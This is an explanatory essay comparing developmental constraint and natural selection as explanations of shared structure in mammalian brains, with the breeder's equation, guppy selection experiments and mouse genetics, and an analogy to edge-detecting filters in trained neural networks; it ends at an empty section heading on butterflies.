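# Developmental constraint and natural selection as explanations of shared structure, in brains and in trained neural networks

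## What does it mean to explain a shared structure by constraint or by selection?

Developmental constraint and natural selection are the two main explanations biologists offer when different species share a structure. In an explanation by constraint, species share the structure because development produces some arrangements easily and others rarely or never. In an explanation by selection, the alternatives did arise, but the individuals that had them left fewer descendants. Both can be true of the same structure, and much of the dispute is over how much each contributed. People who study artificial neural networks face a similar question, because networks trained separately by different groups often develop similar internal structures.

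*Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995) showed that, across 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores, the size of each major brain part can be closely predicted from the size of the whole brain. The proportions change as brains get bigger, but they change in a regular way across all these animals. This is puzzling because one might have expected animals with different ways of life to need different proportions.

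The other puzzle comes from computer vision. A network for recognising images usually begins with small filters, grids of numbers that the program slides across the picture. Before training, their output is nonsense. After training, many of them respond to an edge at a particular angle or to a small blob. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that this often happens whatever the training task, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) already treated it as common knowledge for networks that learn from natural images. No programmer writes the edge detectors in, and networks that start from random numbers cannot have inherited them from one another.

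Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades about what is wrong with concluding too quickly that a shared structure is simply the best one for the job. That conclusion is easy to reach for both brains and trained neural networks.

### Selection, constraint and descent

Natural selection is the change or maintenance of a trait because some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Under stabilising selection, individuals with intermediate values of a trait do better than those towards either end of the range, so the average stays the same. A structure that has not changed in fifty million years may therefore have been under selection the whole time.

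A 1985 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith and colleagues gives the standard definition of developmental constraint, quoted in *The logic of monsters* (Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024): "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability" that arises from the make-up or dynamics of the developing organism. (A phenotype is an organism's observable form.) The definition therefore covers tendencies as well as absolute limits. According to *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, the term "developmental bias" later became fashionable partly because "constraint" sounded purely negative.

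Alberch, one of the 1985 group, gave the example of two-headed vertebrates, which occasionally appear, while three-headed ones seemingly never do. He assumed that such animals die without breeding, so selection over generations cannot have shaped this pattern. He attributed it to how the axis and head form in the embryo.

Cao and colleagues describe evolution as two processes, one that generates variants (mutation, recombination, development) and one that sorts them (selection, migration, chance). Constraint belongs to the first and selection to the second, though the border is not always clear. For example, a vertebrate embryo that makes too little of a signalling protein called Sonic hedgehog cannot pattern its nervous system, and it very likely dies in any environment. This is selection within the embryo, because the variant arose and then failed, although some biologists have called it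 a constraint. Cao and colleagues think that many supposed constraints are selection of this kind.

*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* also raises the deeper objection that a bias is a departure from something, and nobody can say what unbiased production of variants would look like, because variants arise through development. This is an objection to any claim about what development "prevents" in the abstract. It is much weaker against a comparison between two real developmental systems, or a measurement of which variants a population actually produces.

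Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, and convergence is similarity that arose separately. Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014) point out in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* that long hind limbs, for instance, evolved repeatedly in hopping and leaping mammals such as kangaroos, jerboas and tarsiers. Either kind of similarity can result from selection or from developmental constraint. A homologous structure may persist because selection removes variants or because development rarely produces them. Convergence may reflect similar ways of life, tissues that grow by similar rules, or both.

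### Why a use does not explain an origin

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the best-known warning against inferring why a structure exists from what it now does. Its opening example is the central dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two of these arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome set on rounded arches produces these spaces, whether or not the builder wants them. Mosaicists filled each of the four under this dome with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water into the narrowing corner. The pictures suit the spaces so well that a visitor could mistakenly think the spaces were made for them.

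The tiny forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* are reduced homologues of its ancestors' longer forelimbs. Gould and Lewontin thought that they probably shrank as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind limbs. A museum label suggested that the forelimbs helped the animal get up from the ground. They may have done so, but if Gould and Lewontin were right, that use does not explain why they are small.

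A chevron-like pattern on shells is a case closer to the edge detectors. It recurs in every group of molluscs, and in brachiopods, as ribs, grooves or bands of colour. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher could find a function for it in only a minority of species. Some of the coloured clams live buried in sediment, where nothing can see them. Gould and Lewontin inferred that the pattern comes from unevenness in the growing mantle, the tissue that lays down the shell, and that it later became useful in a few species. Its usefulness therefore probably does not explain why it recurs so widely.

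Across the major vertebrate groups, brain size rises roughly as body size to the power 0.66. Gould and Lewontin accepted this as a product of selection because it repeats over so wide a range of animals. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, the exponent is only 0.2 to 0.4. They saw no need to explain this lower figure by selection, because in mice bred for body size alone, brain size also rose, with an exponent of 0.35. The mouse result is better evidence than the repetition across vertebrates, since a growth process common to all vertebrates would also produce a pattern that repeats over a wide range of animals.

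Queller (1995) called the paper a polemic and a "rhetorical masterpiece", and argued that several biologists had effectively answered its case against adaptationism, the habit of explaining traits by selection for their uses. That reply concerns whether biologists in general had gone astray, and does not affect the narrower point that a trait's present use does not establish how it originated.

### The breeder's equation

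How far one trait drags another along is something that geneticists can calculate. When selection acts on several traits at once, the multivariate breeder's equation gives the change in their averages from one generation to the next:

change = G × β

The vector β holds one number for each trait, the selection gradient: how much fitness changes as that trait changes while the others stay fixed. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, meaning how much individuals differ in ways that their offspring inherit. The other entries are covariances, which measure how far inherited differences in one trait go together with inherited differences in another. For two traits, as LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* sets out, the equation unpacks into two lines:

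change in trait 1 = (variance of trait 1 × β₁) + (covariance × β₂)

change in trait 2 = (variance of trait 2 × β₂) + (covariance × β₁)

Suppose two brain regions each have a heritable variance of 1, and the heritable covariance between them is 0.9. Because both variances are 1, the genetic correlation is also 0.9.

| Selection on the two regions, β | Change with covariance 0.9 | Change with no covariance |
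|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −0.9) | (0.19, 0) | (1, −0.9) |

Selection for a larger first region alone also enlarges the second, nine-tenths as much as the first. When selection favours growth in both, the covariance nearly doubles the response. When it favours growth in the first and shrinkage in the second, the first gains only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second loses the same amount, a tenth of the change each would show without the covariance. In the bottom row, the first region grows while the second stays the same size. Selection must then favour a smaller second region almost as strongly as it favours a larger first one, to cancel the second region's correlated growth, and the first grows at about a fifth of the rate it would without the covariance.

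A trait can change because selection acts on other traits that are genetically correlated with it, as happened in a population of Darwin's finches. Of 634 medium ground finches that researchers measured in 1976, only 15 per cent survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds (β = 0.477) and deeper bills (0.528), and if anything shorter bills (−0.144). Yet the next generation's bills were about 3 per cent longer on average, because bill length has genetic correlations of 0.95 with weight and 0.9 with bill depth. A biologist who saw only the longer bills would naturally have looked for the advantage of a long bill.

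A constraint of this kind slows a change without forbidding it. In the two-region example, the response to opposite selection is 1 minus the correlation, so it falls to a hundredth of its uncorrelated value at 0.99 and vanishes only at exactly 1. If selection and G both held steady, a correlation of 0.9 would make one generation's change take ten generations, a negligible delay on the scale of mammalian history. Marchini and colleagues tested a milder case. They bred mice for longer shin bones at unchanged body mass, against genetic correlations of 0.40 and 0.48. Within 14 generations, the shins were 9 to 13 per cent longer than in control mice, while body mass stayed the same. They also note a few experiments that met seemingly unbreakable limits, for instance in changing the colours of a butterfly's eyespots independently of each other.

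G is an imperfect measure of developmental constraint, because covariance can come from mating as well as from development. Two regions may covary because the same genes affect a growth process that builds both, in which case the covariance reflects development. But if females who prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, their offspring inherit genes for both, and the preference and the tail become correlated although no shared growth process connects them.

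### One pattern, several causes

The same arithmetic shows why we cannot infer the cause of a shared pattern from the pattern alone. Suppose that two brain regions have grown by (1, 0.9). If their covariance is 0.9, selection on the first region alone would produce this growth. If their covariance is zero, selection on both regions, with β = (1, 0.9), would produce the same growth. The explanation is largely constraint in the first case and entirely selection in the second, but the resulting brains are identical. Data from more species cannot distinguish the two explanations if each new species fits both.

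An experimenter can distinguish between the two explanations by choosing β. If she breeds animals only for a larger first region, the second region should grow by 0.9 if constraint explains the shared structure, and stay the same if selection does.

Gould and Lewontin made the same complaint about a study of behaviour. David Barash placed a stuffed male beside the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates less each time. Barash reasoned that a male has less to fear from a rival once the eggs are laid. But the males might have recognised the dummy from earlier visits. Barash did not show the dummy to any male for the first time after laying, which would have distinguished the two explanations. When another team repeated the work in a related species and found no attacks on females after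 the males had inspected the dummy, they proposed a new adaptive reason for the difference.

Measuring a living population can sometimes partly substitute for an experiment. Wing shape has barely changed across the fruit-fly family, although flies within a species have plenty of heritable variation in every direction measured, which is evidence against an absolute constraint. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, recorded the wings and breeding success of 1,806 flies and found that those with wings far from the average shape, especially males, left fewer offspring. In a model of long-term evolution, selection of this strength was enough to keep the species' wings as similar as they are. But the model fits only with a small effective population of about 140 flies, while some estimates for the species exceed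 a million. The result is therefore better evidence that selection could have kept the wings similar than that it did.

That selection probably did not act on the wing itself. Flies without cross-veins in their wings bred as well as the rest, though only 29 flies lacked them, and Brändén and De Lisle suspect that genes which alter wing shape also damage something else. Selection also could not explain why wings vary more in some directions than in others, a pattern they attribute to development. So explaining one structure may require both selection and developmental constraint, for different aspects of it.

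A breeding experiment measures only how tightly development links two traits now, and past selection may have helped create that link. Marchini and colleagues suppose that it did for limb length and body mass, because an animal whose legs are badly matched to its weight moves poorly.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, with a fixed plan for combining them with an input. This plan, called the architecture, specifies how many layers of units the network has and how the units are connected. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative totals with zero. The number a unit passes on is its activation.

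An edge detector needs very little of this. The Sobel filter, which engineers designed by hand, covers a three-by-three patch of pixels. It multiplies the left column by −1, −2 and −1, ignores the middle column, multiplies the right column by 1, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The total is zero on an evenly lit patch, and 4 if the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1).

Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network by hand. The seed, the random starting point of a training run, fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the examples. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times, without any instruction to detect edges. Its update rule has much the same form as the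 breeder's equation.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues traced one in InceptionV1, an image network. In this circuit, a unit that responds to a large curve receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors whose orientation matches the curve at each point, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.

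As with brains, shared structure in networks has two possible explanations. Networks may learn edge detectors because any network that does well on photographs needs them, or because the architecture and gradient descent arrive at them more readily than at other filters that would work equally well. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, build on a finding that millions of filters from different layers, architectures and datasets fall into a few classes, which resemble a smooth blur and its derivatives. The derivatives are edge detectors. Earlier theorists had derived the same family from assumptions about symmetry in images, without using a network, which is some reason to attribute the filters to the images. Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced one network's learned filters with eight idealised ones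 and lost very little accuracy. This shows that the eight are sufficient, but not whether a quite different set would have done as well or whether training would ever have found it. To find out, an experimenter can change either the architecture or the images, keep the other fixed, and train again from a new seed, which is impossible with the evolution of mammals.

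## Why do the parts of mammalian brains grow in step?

In brain research, concerted evolution means that brain parts tend to change size together, and mosaic evolution means that one part changes size independently of the others. Mammals show both, but biologists disagree about how much of each has occurred. They also disagree about whether parts change together because of how brains develop or because selection favours matching sizes.

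The developmental explanation comes from *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, by Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington. They used measurements of eleven structures: the medulla (where the spinal cord joins the brain), midbrain, cerebellum, diencephalon (which contains the thalamus), striatum, septum, hippocampus, olfactory bulb and three kinds of cortex. In big-brained mammals, the largest of the three is the neocortex, or isocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain. According to Willemet's *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* (2012), whole-brain size accounted for more than 96 per cent of the variance in the size of these structures.

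Biologists usually relate the size of a brain part, y, to the size of the brain, x, with a power law, y = kxᵃ, where k is a constant. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope a. As brains get larger, a part takes up a growing share of the brain if its exponent a is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1. *Testing hypotheses of developmental constraints on mammalian brain partition evolution, using marsupials* (Carlisle, Selwood and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in adult marsupials, the exponent is 1.2 for the cerebral hemispheres and 0.86 for the medulla, each measured against the rest of the brain. When the rest of the brain is ten times larger, the hemispheres are therefore about 16 times larger and the medulla about 7 times larger.

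This affects which brains count as unusual. Charvet and Finlay (2018) argue in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* that the human cortex is as large as the power law predicts for a brain of that size. Many researchers had concluded that selection must have singled out the human cortex, because cortex makes up over 80 per cent of the human brain and around 20 per cent of a shrew's. Several whales and dolphins have larger brains than ours, and proportionately even more cortex.

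The olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, is the exception. Willemet reanalysed a larger collection of 376 species using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements along which species differ most. The first combination explained 95 per cent of the variance and involved every structure except the olfactory bulb, which dominated the second. In the adult marsupials, the size of the rest of the brain accounts for only 72 per cent of the variance in the bulb's size, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for each of the other six parts.

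### Late equals large

Finlay and Darlington explained the regularity by the timing of neurogenesis, the production of neurons. Precursor cells in the embryo divide repeatedly, then stop dividing and become neurons, and in each structure this output peaks on a particular day. They compiled peak days for a rhesus monkey, a cat, four rodents and a marsupial. With 51 structures and seven species there were 357 dates to find, and the literature supplied 174, as Nagarajan and Jonkman (2013), in *A Neural Network Model to Translate Brain Developmental Events across Mammalian Species*, recount. Finlay and Darlington estimated the rest with a regression of this form:

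log(day − 7) = species term + structure term

Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so a species' slower schedule multiplies every date after the first week by the same factor.

The 174 published dates fit the equation well, which is evidence that the order is conserved. The dates the equation filled in are not evidence of this, because it puts the structures in the same order in every species. However, a later version of the model, which included humans, needed two extra terms because cortical structures and limbic structures, such as the hippocampus and septum, departed from the common timetable in primates. The brain volumes and timing data also come from mostly different groups of mammals. Finlay and Darlington had volumes for primates, bats and insectivores, but of the seven species with timing data, only the monkey belongs to any of those groups.

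Structures that produce their neurons late enlarge most steeply as brains get bigger, a pattern known as "late equals large". A toy calculation shows why stretching the timetable of development might have this effect. Suppose that each structure starts from one precursor cell, that every cell divides in two in each cycle, and that an early structure forms over 10 cycles and a late one over 20. Stretching the timetable by 20 per cent adds two cycles to the early structure and four to the late one, so the early structure ends up with 4 times as many cells as before and the late one with 16 times as many.

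| Structure | Cycles | Cells | Cycles after stretching | Cells after stretching | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 1,024 | 12 | 4,096 | 4-fold |
| Late | 20 | 1,048,576 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 16-fold |

The same stretch gives the early structure two more doublings and the late one four more. However far the timetable is stretched, the late structure goes through twice as many doublings as the early one, so its number of cells is the square of the early structure's. This is a power law with an exponent of 2, so species that differ only in how far they stretch the timetable would fall on a straight line on logarithmic axes. A single change to the timetable can therefore produce the kind of regularity that Finlay and Darlington found.

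Real development is much less tidy than the toy model. Precursors leave the cell cycle gradually, and many young neurons die. Regions start with different numbers of founding cells, and the cycle varies in length. It is longer for cortical precursors in primates than in rodents. The model also counts cells, whereas the data on 131 species are volumes, which depend on how large the cells are and how densely they are packed. The model's exponent of 2 is also far too steep, since in the marsupials the exponent for the hemispheres is only about 1.4 times that for the medulla.

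If brains do develop roughly in this way, selection can easily lengthen or shorten the whole schedule, but enlarging one structure alone is difficult. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for any behavioural ability would most likely enlarge the entire brain except its olfactory parts.

### The thalamus, the ear and the shark

Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001), in *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, returned to the 131 species to answer the objection that the pattern came from differences between taxonomic groups. Using multiple regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others fixed, they found that for nine of the eleven structures, taxonomic group and body size mattered less than how the structures varied together. The order of neurogenesis also predicted the relative scaling of individual nuclei within the thalamus. They suggested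 that the large isocortex might be a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense, meaning that it arose as a by-product of growing a big brain and animals later put it to use. They accepted that selection sometimes enlarges particular areas, but considered this a minor factor. In a reply to commentators, they wrote that they were making "no case for exclusivity".

Some of the best support for developmental constraint comes from surveys in which researchers looked for specialised brains and did not find them. Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, describe a survey of ten auditory nuclei below the cortex in 53 mammals. The volumes of the nuclei were highly correlated, and overall brain size predicted them. The three species with the most unexpectedly large nuclei were the little brown bat, the beaver and the laboratory mouse. Auditory specialisation is plausible in the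 little brown bat, which hunts by echo, but the other small bats in the survey had nuclei of about the expected size, and nobody had considered beavers auditory specialists.

A related pattern occurs far outside the mammals. In *A conserved pattern of brain scaling from sharks to primates* (2010), Kara Yopak and colleagues reported that in sharks and their relatives, total brain size closely predicts the size of every part except the olfactory bulbs. The parts that increase most steeply with brain size are the cerebellum and the telencephalon, the division of the forebrain that in mammals includes the neocortex. In *Comparative Brain Morphology of the Greenland and Pacific Sleeper Sharks* (2019), which covers more than 80 species and corrects for shared ancestry, brain size explains 96 per cent of the variance in the size of the telencephalon and 80 per cent for the olfactory bulbs. Within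 the sleeper sharks' family, the bulbs make up between 11 and 33 per cent of the brain.

Sharks and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 450 million years ago. Stabilising selection could have preserved the pattern for that long, and Finlay herself came to think it must have played a part. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and Anderson and Finlay call it "implausible in the extreme" that a disadvantageous pattern of cell division would have lasted so long. They still think conserved neurogenesis produces the regular scaling, but they now want an adaptive explanation of why animals kept that form of neurogenesis.

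### The mosaic reply

In 2000 the biologists Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued from data on primates and insectivores that mosaic change had been important. Their first finding was that primates have about five times as much neocortex as insectivores, even after allowing for the way neocortex scales with the rest of the brain. Biologists call this a grade shift, meaning that a whole group lies on a different scaling line, whereas a stretched developmental timetable moves a species along the same line.

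Barton and Harvey also found that structures with strong anatomical and functional links tended to change in size together, independently of change elsewhere in the brain. For example, if a lineage's hippocampus grew more than the change in the rest of its brain would predict, structures connected to it tended to do so too. They compared evolutionary changes because closely related species with similar brains do not count as many independent cases. A uniform stretch of the timetable does not explain why these departures follow the brain's wiring.

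Stout (2001), commenting on the reanalysis, found that primate data supported Finlay's general conclusion, but also that the parts of the primate visual system varied together as a separate unit. Stout thought this suggested adaptive specialisation.

Heavy use of a sense can enlarge the branching connections of neurons all along its pathway, so a single change in the eye might enlarge several visual regions without selection on each. Anderson and Finlay raise this possibility for brain volumes. This explanation works less well for numbers of neurons. Finlay had once hoped to show that a larger eye would save neurons from early death throughout the visual system, but when experimenters directed much more retinal input than normal to the midbrain and thalamus, the extra input had little effect. A change in neuron number at one point in a circuit did not spread beyond the neighbouring structure.

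### Opposite conclusions from the same brains

Both camps relied mainly on the same volumes, collected by the anatomist Heinz Stephan and his collaborators. They could disagree partly because explaining 96 per cent of the variance leaves room for larger differences than the figure suggests. Suppose that one standard deviation in the size of some structure, across all species, is a factor of ten. If brain size explains 96 per cent of the variance on a logarithmic scale, the remaining standard deviation is the square root of 0.04, or a fifth, of the original, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6. Two species with equally large brains, one a standard deviation above the line and the other a standard deviation below, would then differ 2.5-fold in that structure. Finlay and Darlington regarded two- to threefold differences as consistent with concerted evolution, but someone who studies how animals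 find food or mates might consider a 2.5-fold difference in the hippocampus the most interesting fact about two species.

Grade shifts can also distort the slopes. Suppose the neocortex grows in exact proportion to the rest of the brain in both insectivores and primates, but primates have five times as much neocortex for a given size of the rest of the brain. If the rest of the brain is ten times larger in the average primate than in the average insectivore, the neocortex is 50 times larger. On a log-log plot, a line through the two averages has a slope of log 50 / log 10, or about 1.7, although the slope within each group is 1. Barton and Harvey suspected that "late equals large" was partly an artefact of this kind.

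Willemet's reanalysis suggests that both sides were partly right. Willemet analysed ten groups of mammals separately and compared each structure with a core made up of the medulla, midbrain, diencephalon and striatum. The exponent for the neocortex was above 1 in all ten groups, ranging from 1.10 to 1.32, so its growth appears disproportionate not just because earlier analyses pooled the groups. But the exponents differed significantly between groups, and some structures had an exponent above 1 in one group and below 1 in another. The exponent for the hippocampus, for example, was 0.84 in Old World fruit bats and 1.33 in vesper bats. Outside the bats, the groups differed significantly only in the exponents for the neocortex and cerebellum. A conserved rule for all mammals is therefore too simple, although brain parts scale regularly within most groups.

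The deepest disagreement was over how to explain the 96 per cent. Finlay and Darlington attributed it to development and the remainder to mosaic evolution. Montgomery, Mundy and Barton, in *Brain evolution and development* (2016), call this a misconception. Animals use brain regions together, so selection that enlarges one region may also favour enlarging the regions that exchange signals with it, even if each grows under separate genetic control. Functional systems run through the whole brain, so selection on them could make nearly all its parts grow in step. They call this functional constraint, but it is a form of natural selection, because animals with mismatched parts leave fewer descendants.

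Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021), in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, used a simulation to test whether brain components could evolve in step because they depend on one another to function. They simulated populations of 100 individuals, each with a brain made of several components, evolving over 100 generations. One setting controlled how far the components developed together, and another how far each component's usefulness depended on the others. When the components developed quite independently but depended heavily on one another, their sizes stayed fairly similar. So concerted evolution does not by itself show that development couples the parts.

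### Dunbar's objection

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argued in *Confounding explanations*, a commentary on the 2001 reanalysis, that developmental and functional explanations are complementary and had been wrongly set against each other. He accepted that there are developmental regularities in how brain components evolve, but rejected the inference that the structures must have grown first and acquired their uses later.

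The breeder's equation shows how the functional and developmental explanations can both be right. If selection favours a larger neocortex because of what animals do with it, and development ties brain parts together, the other parts grow too, through the genetic covariances in G. Function then explains why the brain grew, and development explains why the medulla grew along with the neocortex. In this case the neocortex is not a spandrel, even if "late equals large" is entirely correct. It would be a spandrel only if selection had been acting on some other part or on the brain as a whole, which scaling data cannot establish.

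Dunbar's point leaves open whether the medulla grew because of G or because a larger neocortex made a larger medulla useful. But it removes one reason for thinking that evidence for a developmental regularity is evidence against selection. Avin and colleagues extended the idea by simulating competition between populations with different degrees of developmental coupling. With a moderate penalty for brain tissue, the coupled population tended to win when the components depended heavily on one another, and the uncoupled one tended to win when they did not. Selection for well-matched parts might therefore have produced the developmental coupling. The simulation contains no measurements of real brains, so it shows only that this could happen.

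### Neurons, growth and newer comparisons

Montgomery and colleagues concluded in 2016 that functional constraints are the main cause of the observed scaling. They relied heavily on breeding experiments and gene mapping, but also used neuron counts, which test the "late equals large" hypothesis more directly than volumes do. If longer neurogenesis makes the neocortex disproportionately large, it should also give the neocortex a growing share of the brain's neurons. Yet across species, the ratio of neuron numbers in the neocortex and cerebellum stays fairly constant, while the ratio of their volumes varies substantially. Both structures develop late, so the constant neuron ratio need not contradict the hypothesis, but it does mean that neuron production can't explain the changes in relative volume.

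Something similar happens within the neocortex, where the rear finishes making neurons later than the front. The rear should therefore gain volume faster, but the front takes up a growing share in larger brains. Christine Charvet, Finlay and others had pointed out that neurons are packed more densely at the rear, and increasingly so in large-brained species, as expected from longer neurogenesis there. The timing of neurogenesis may therefore predict where neurons go better than it predicts which regions become large. Charvet and colleagues (2017) also found that a longer developmental schedule is associated with disproportionately many neurons of certain types, such as those in the upper layers of the neocortex.

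The volume of a brain part can be a poor guide to how many neurons it has. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) compared 41 species and found that the olfactory bulbs of even-toed hoofed mammals are nearly ten times larger than those of rodents and primates with similar numbers of bulb neurons. The olfactory bulb's departure from the pattern of growing in step also varies between groups of mammals. *Greater addition of neurons to the olfactory bulb* (2014) found that, as brains get larger, the bulb gains neurons faster than the cortex in insectivores, at the same rate in rodents and their relatives, and independently of the cortex in primates.

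Carlisle and colleagues scanned young wallabies, possums and opossums of different ages to track the growth of whole brain parts. If a single timetable governed growth, the parts should scale alike in all three species or differ in ways that adult brain size predicts. The cerebral hemispheres did scale alike, and the medulla possibly did too, but the other parts differed between species in ways that did not follow adult brain size. The hemispheres also began to grow an estimated 4 to 12 days before the cerebellum, although they should have started later if the largest part starts last. These results are only moderate evidence against a simple version of the theory, because Carlisle and colleagues warn that their estimates of when growth began are unreliable, and because a region can start to swell long before or after its neurons form.

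Willemet (2020), in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, judged that the evidence was now against the strong developmental theory, but also found functional constraint unsatisfactory because its supporters had never specified which selection pressures act on the various systems or shown that these pressures rise and fall together. Willemet proposed instead that selection acts mainly on the properties of individual components, and that the components scale together because the pressures on them are correlated. This proposal does not assume that a larger region simply does more of the same job, but it still requires measurements of those pressures.

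Recent studies tend to find both patterns. *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* (2026) reports that the growing brain of this salamander shows both the integration associated with concerted evolution and the separate modules associated with mosaic evolution. *An anatomical and connectivity atlas of the tree shrew brain* (2026) describes a mammal whose cerebellum and hippocampus appear to have evolved separately. Its cerebellum is unusually large, as is that of the red-bellied tree squirrel, a distant relative that is also an agile climber. The atlas attributes this to the demands of moving through trees. The similarity between the two climbers makes that plausible, but comparing many climbing and ground-living species would test it much better.

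Avin and colleagues describe the dispute as one about relative significance. Both camps already expect some examples of each pattern, so finding more is unlikely to settle it. It is more informative to test whether individuals within a species inherit the sizes of their brain parts together or separately.

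## Can selection separate what development ties together?

Selection can often separate traits that development ties together, sometimes within a few generations, but this varies from trait to trait. Breeders have changed the size of one part of a fish's brain relative to the rest, and have produced butterflies with a large eyespot beside a small one. When biologists tried to change the colours of two butterfly eyespots in opposite directions, they made almost no progress, although the eyespots' colours had seemed about as tightly linked as their sizes.

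### Breeding guppies for one brain region

In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) bred guppies for a large or small telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. They could not measure the brain regions of living fish, so they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and estimated the volumes of six regions from photographs. Out of 75 pairs, they kept the offspring of the 15 with the largest relative telencephalons for one line, the 15 with the smallest for another, and 15 random pairs as a control. They repeated this selection in each generation and ran the experiment in three separate populations.

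After four generations, the telencephalon was 10.1 per cent larger in upward-selected females than in downward-selected ones, and 9.5 per cent larger in males. None of the other five regions differed significantly. The difference seems large enough to affect behaviour. According to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, fish with larger telencephalons did better in several cognitive tests, and their shoals decided faster how to avoid a model predator.

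An earlier experiment selected guppies for whole-brain size relative to body size. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a 13.6 per cent difference between the large- and small-brained lines after four generations. Kotrschal (2017), in *Evolution of brain region volumes during artificial selection for relative brain size*, used X-ray scans to measure 11 brain regions in these fish and found that the regions' proportions had not changed.

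| | Selection on the telencephalon | Selection on the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Trait selected | Telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain | Brain relative to the body |
| Difference after four generations | 10.1% in females, 9.5% in males | 13.6% |
| Proportions of the brain | Telencephalon changed; no significant change in five other regions | No change in 11 regions |
| Offspring | No detectable difference in first broods | Fewer in the large-brained lines |

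If brain regions varied independently, breeding for a larger brain should not enlarge them all by the same percentage. A 10 per cent increase in a region that makes up 40 per cent of the brain adds eight times as much tissue as the same increase in a region that makes up 5 per cent, so selection for total size would act much more strongly on the large region. If both had the same heritable variation in percentage terms, the large region would grow by a percentage eight times as great. The unchanged proportions therefore suggest that something ties the regions together, and the telencephalon experiment shows that selection can overcome it.

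Whole-brain selection is a poor test of the finer claim that late-developing parts take up a growing share of larger brains. In marsupials, the cerebral hemispheres scale with the rest of the brain with an exponent of 1.2. At that exponent, a 14 per cent increase in the rest of the brain would raise the ratio of the hemispheres to the rest by less than 3 per cent, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

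The telencephalon experiment is also compatible with some coupling. On the logarithmic scale that Fong and colleagues used, the telencephalon differed by 0.046 between the upward and downward lines. For the optic tectum, a visual region, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.023 to 0.010, which rules out a similar increase. For the cerebellum it ran from −0.063 to 0.054, so the cerebellum could have changed as much as the telencephalon did. The rest of the brain, taken as a whole, was also slightly larger for a given body length in the upward lines, but not significantly so. Because the breeders selected for relative telencephalon size, they selected directly against any tendency of the regions to grow together. They showed that strong selection can quickly change a brain's proportions, but this could happen even with a good deal of developmental coupling.

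Fong and colleagues add that artificial selection shows what is possible, which may differ from what happens in the wild. A wild guppy's brain has to fit inside its skull, and the fish has to find enough food to fuel it. Regular feeding in the laboratory may have hidden some of the brain's energy demands.

### Genes for parts of a mouse's brain

Genetic mapping helps to explain why a brain region can respond so quickly. Researchers measure many related mice that carry different combinations of genetic variants, then look for loci (places in the genome) where one variant goes with a larger brain region. If all the parts grew together because of shared genes, the same loci should affect all of them. In 2012 a team led by Reinmar Hager reported that different regions mostly had different loci, and that the sizes of the parts correlated only weakly with the size of the whole brain. Fong and colleagues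 put the number of mice in that study at about 10,000.

An earlier mapping study, *Genomic regulation of natural variation in cortical and noncortical brain volume*, also found that different parts of the genome influence the neocortex and the rest of the brain. Body size accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variance in neocortical volume, but nearly 30 per cent of the variance in the volume of the rest of the brain.

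These results are good evidence that mice have the heritable variation needed for mosaic change, but weaker evidence that mammalian brains evolved that way. A mapping study finds the loci with the largest effects, and could miss many loci that each have a small effect on several brain regions. Brain size also varies far less among mice than across mammal species, so scatter that is negligible across species could hide the relationship between region size and brain size within a single species.

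Avin and colleagues also caution that many of the variants in a population may be slightly harmful ones that selection has not yet removed. If the mutations that eventually spread are of a different kind, they might affect the whole brain, even though the variants geneticists find today mostly affect single parts.

### Two experiments on one butterfly

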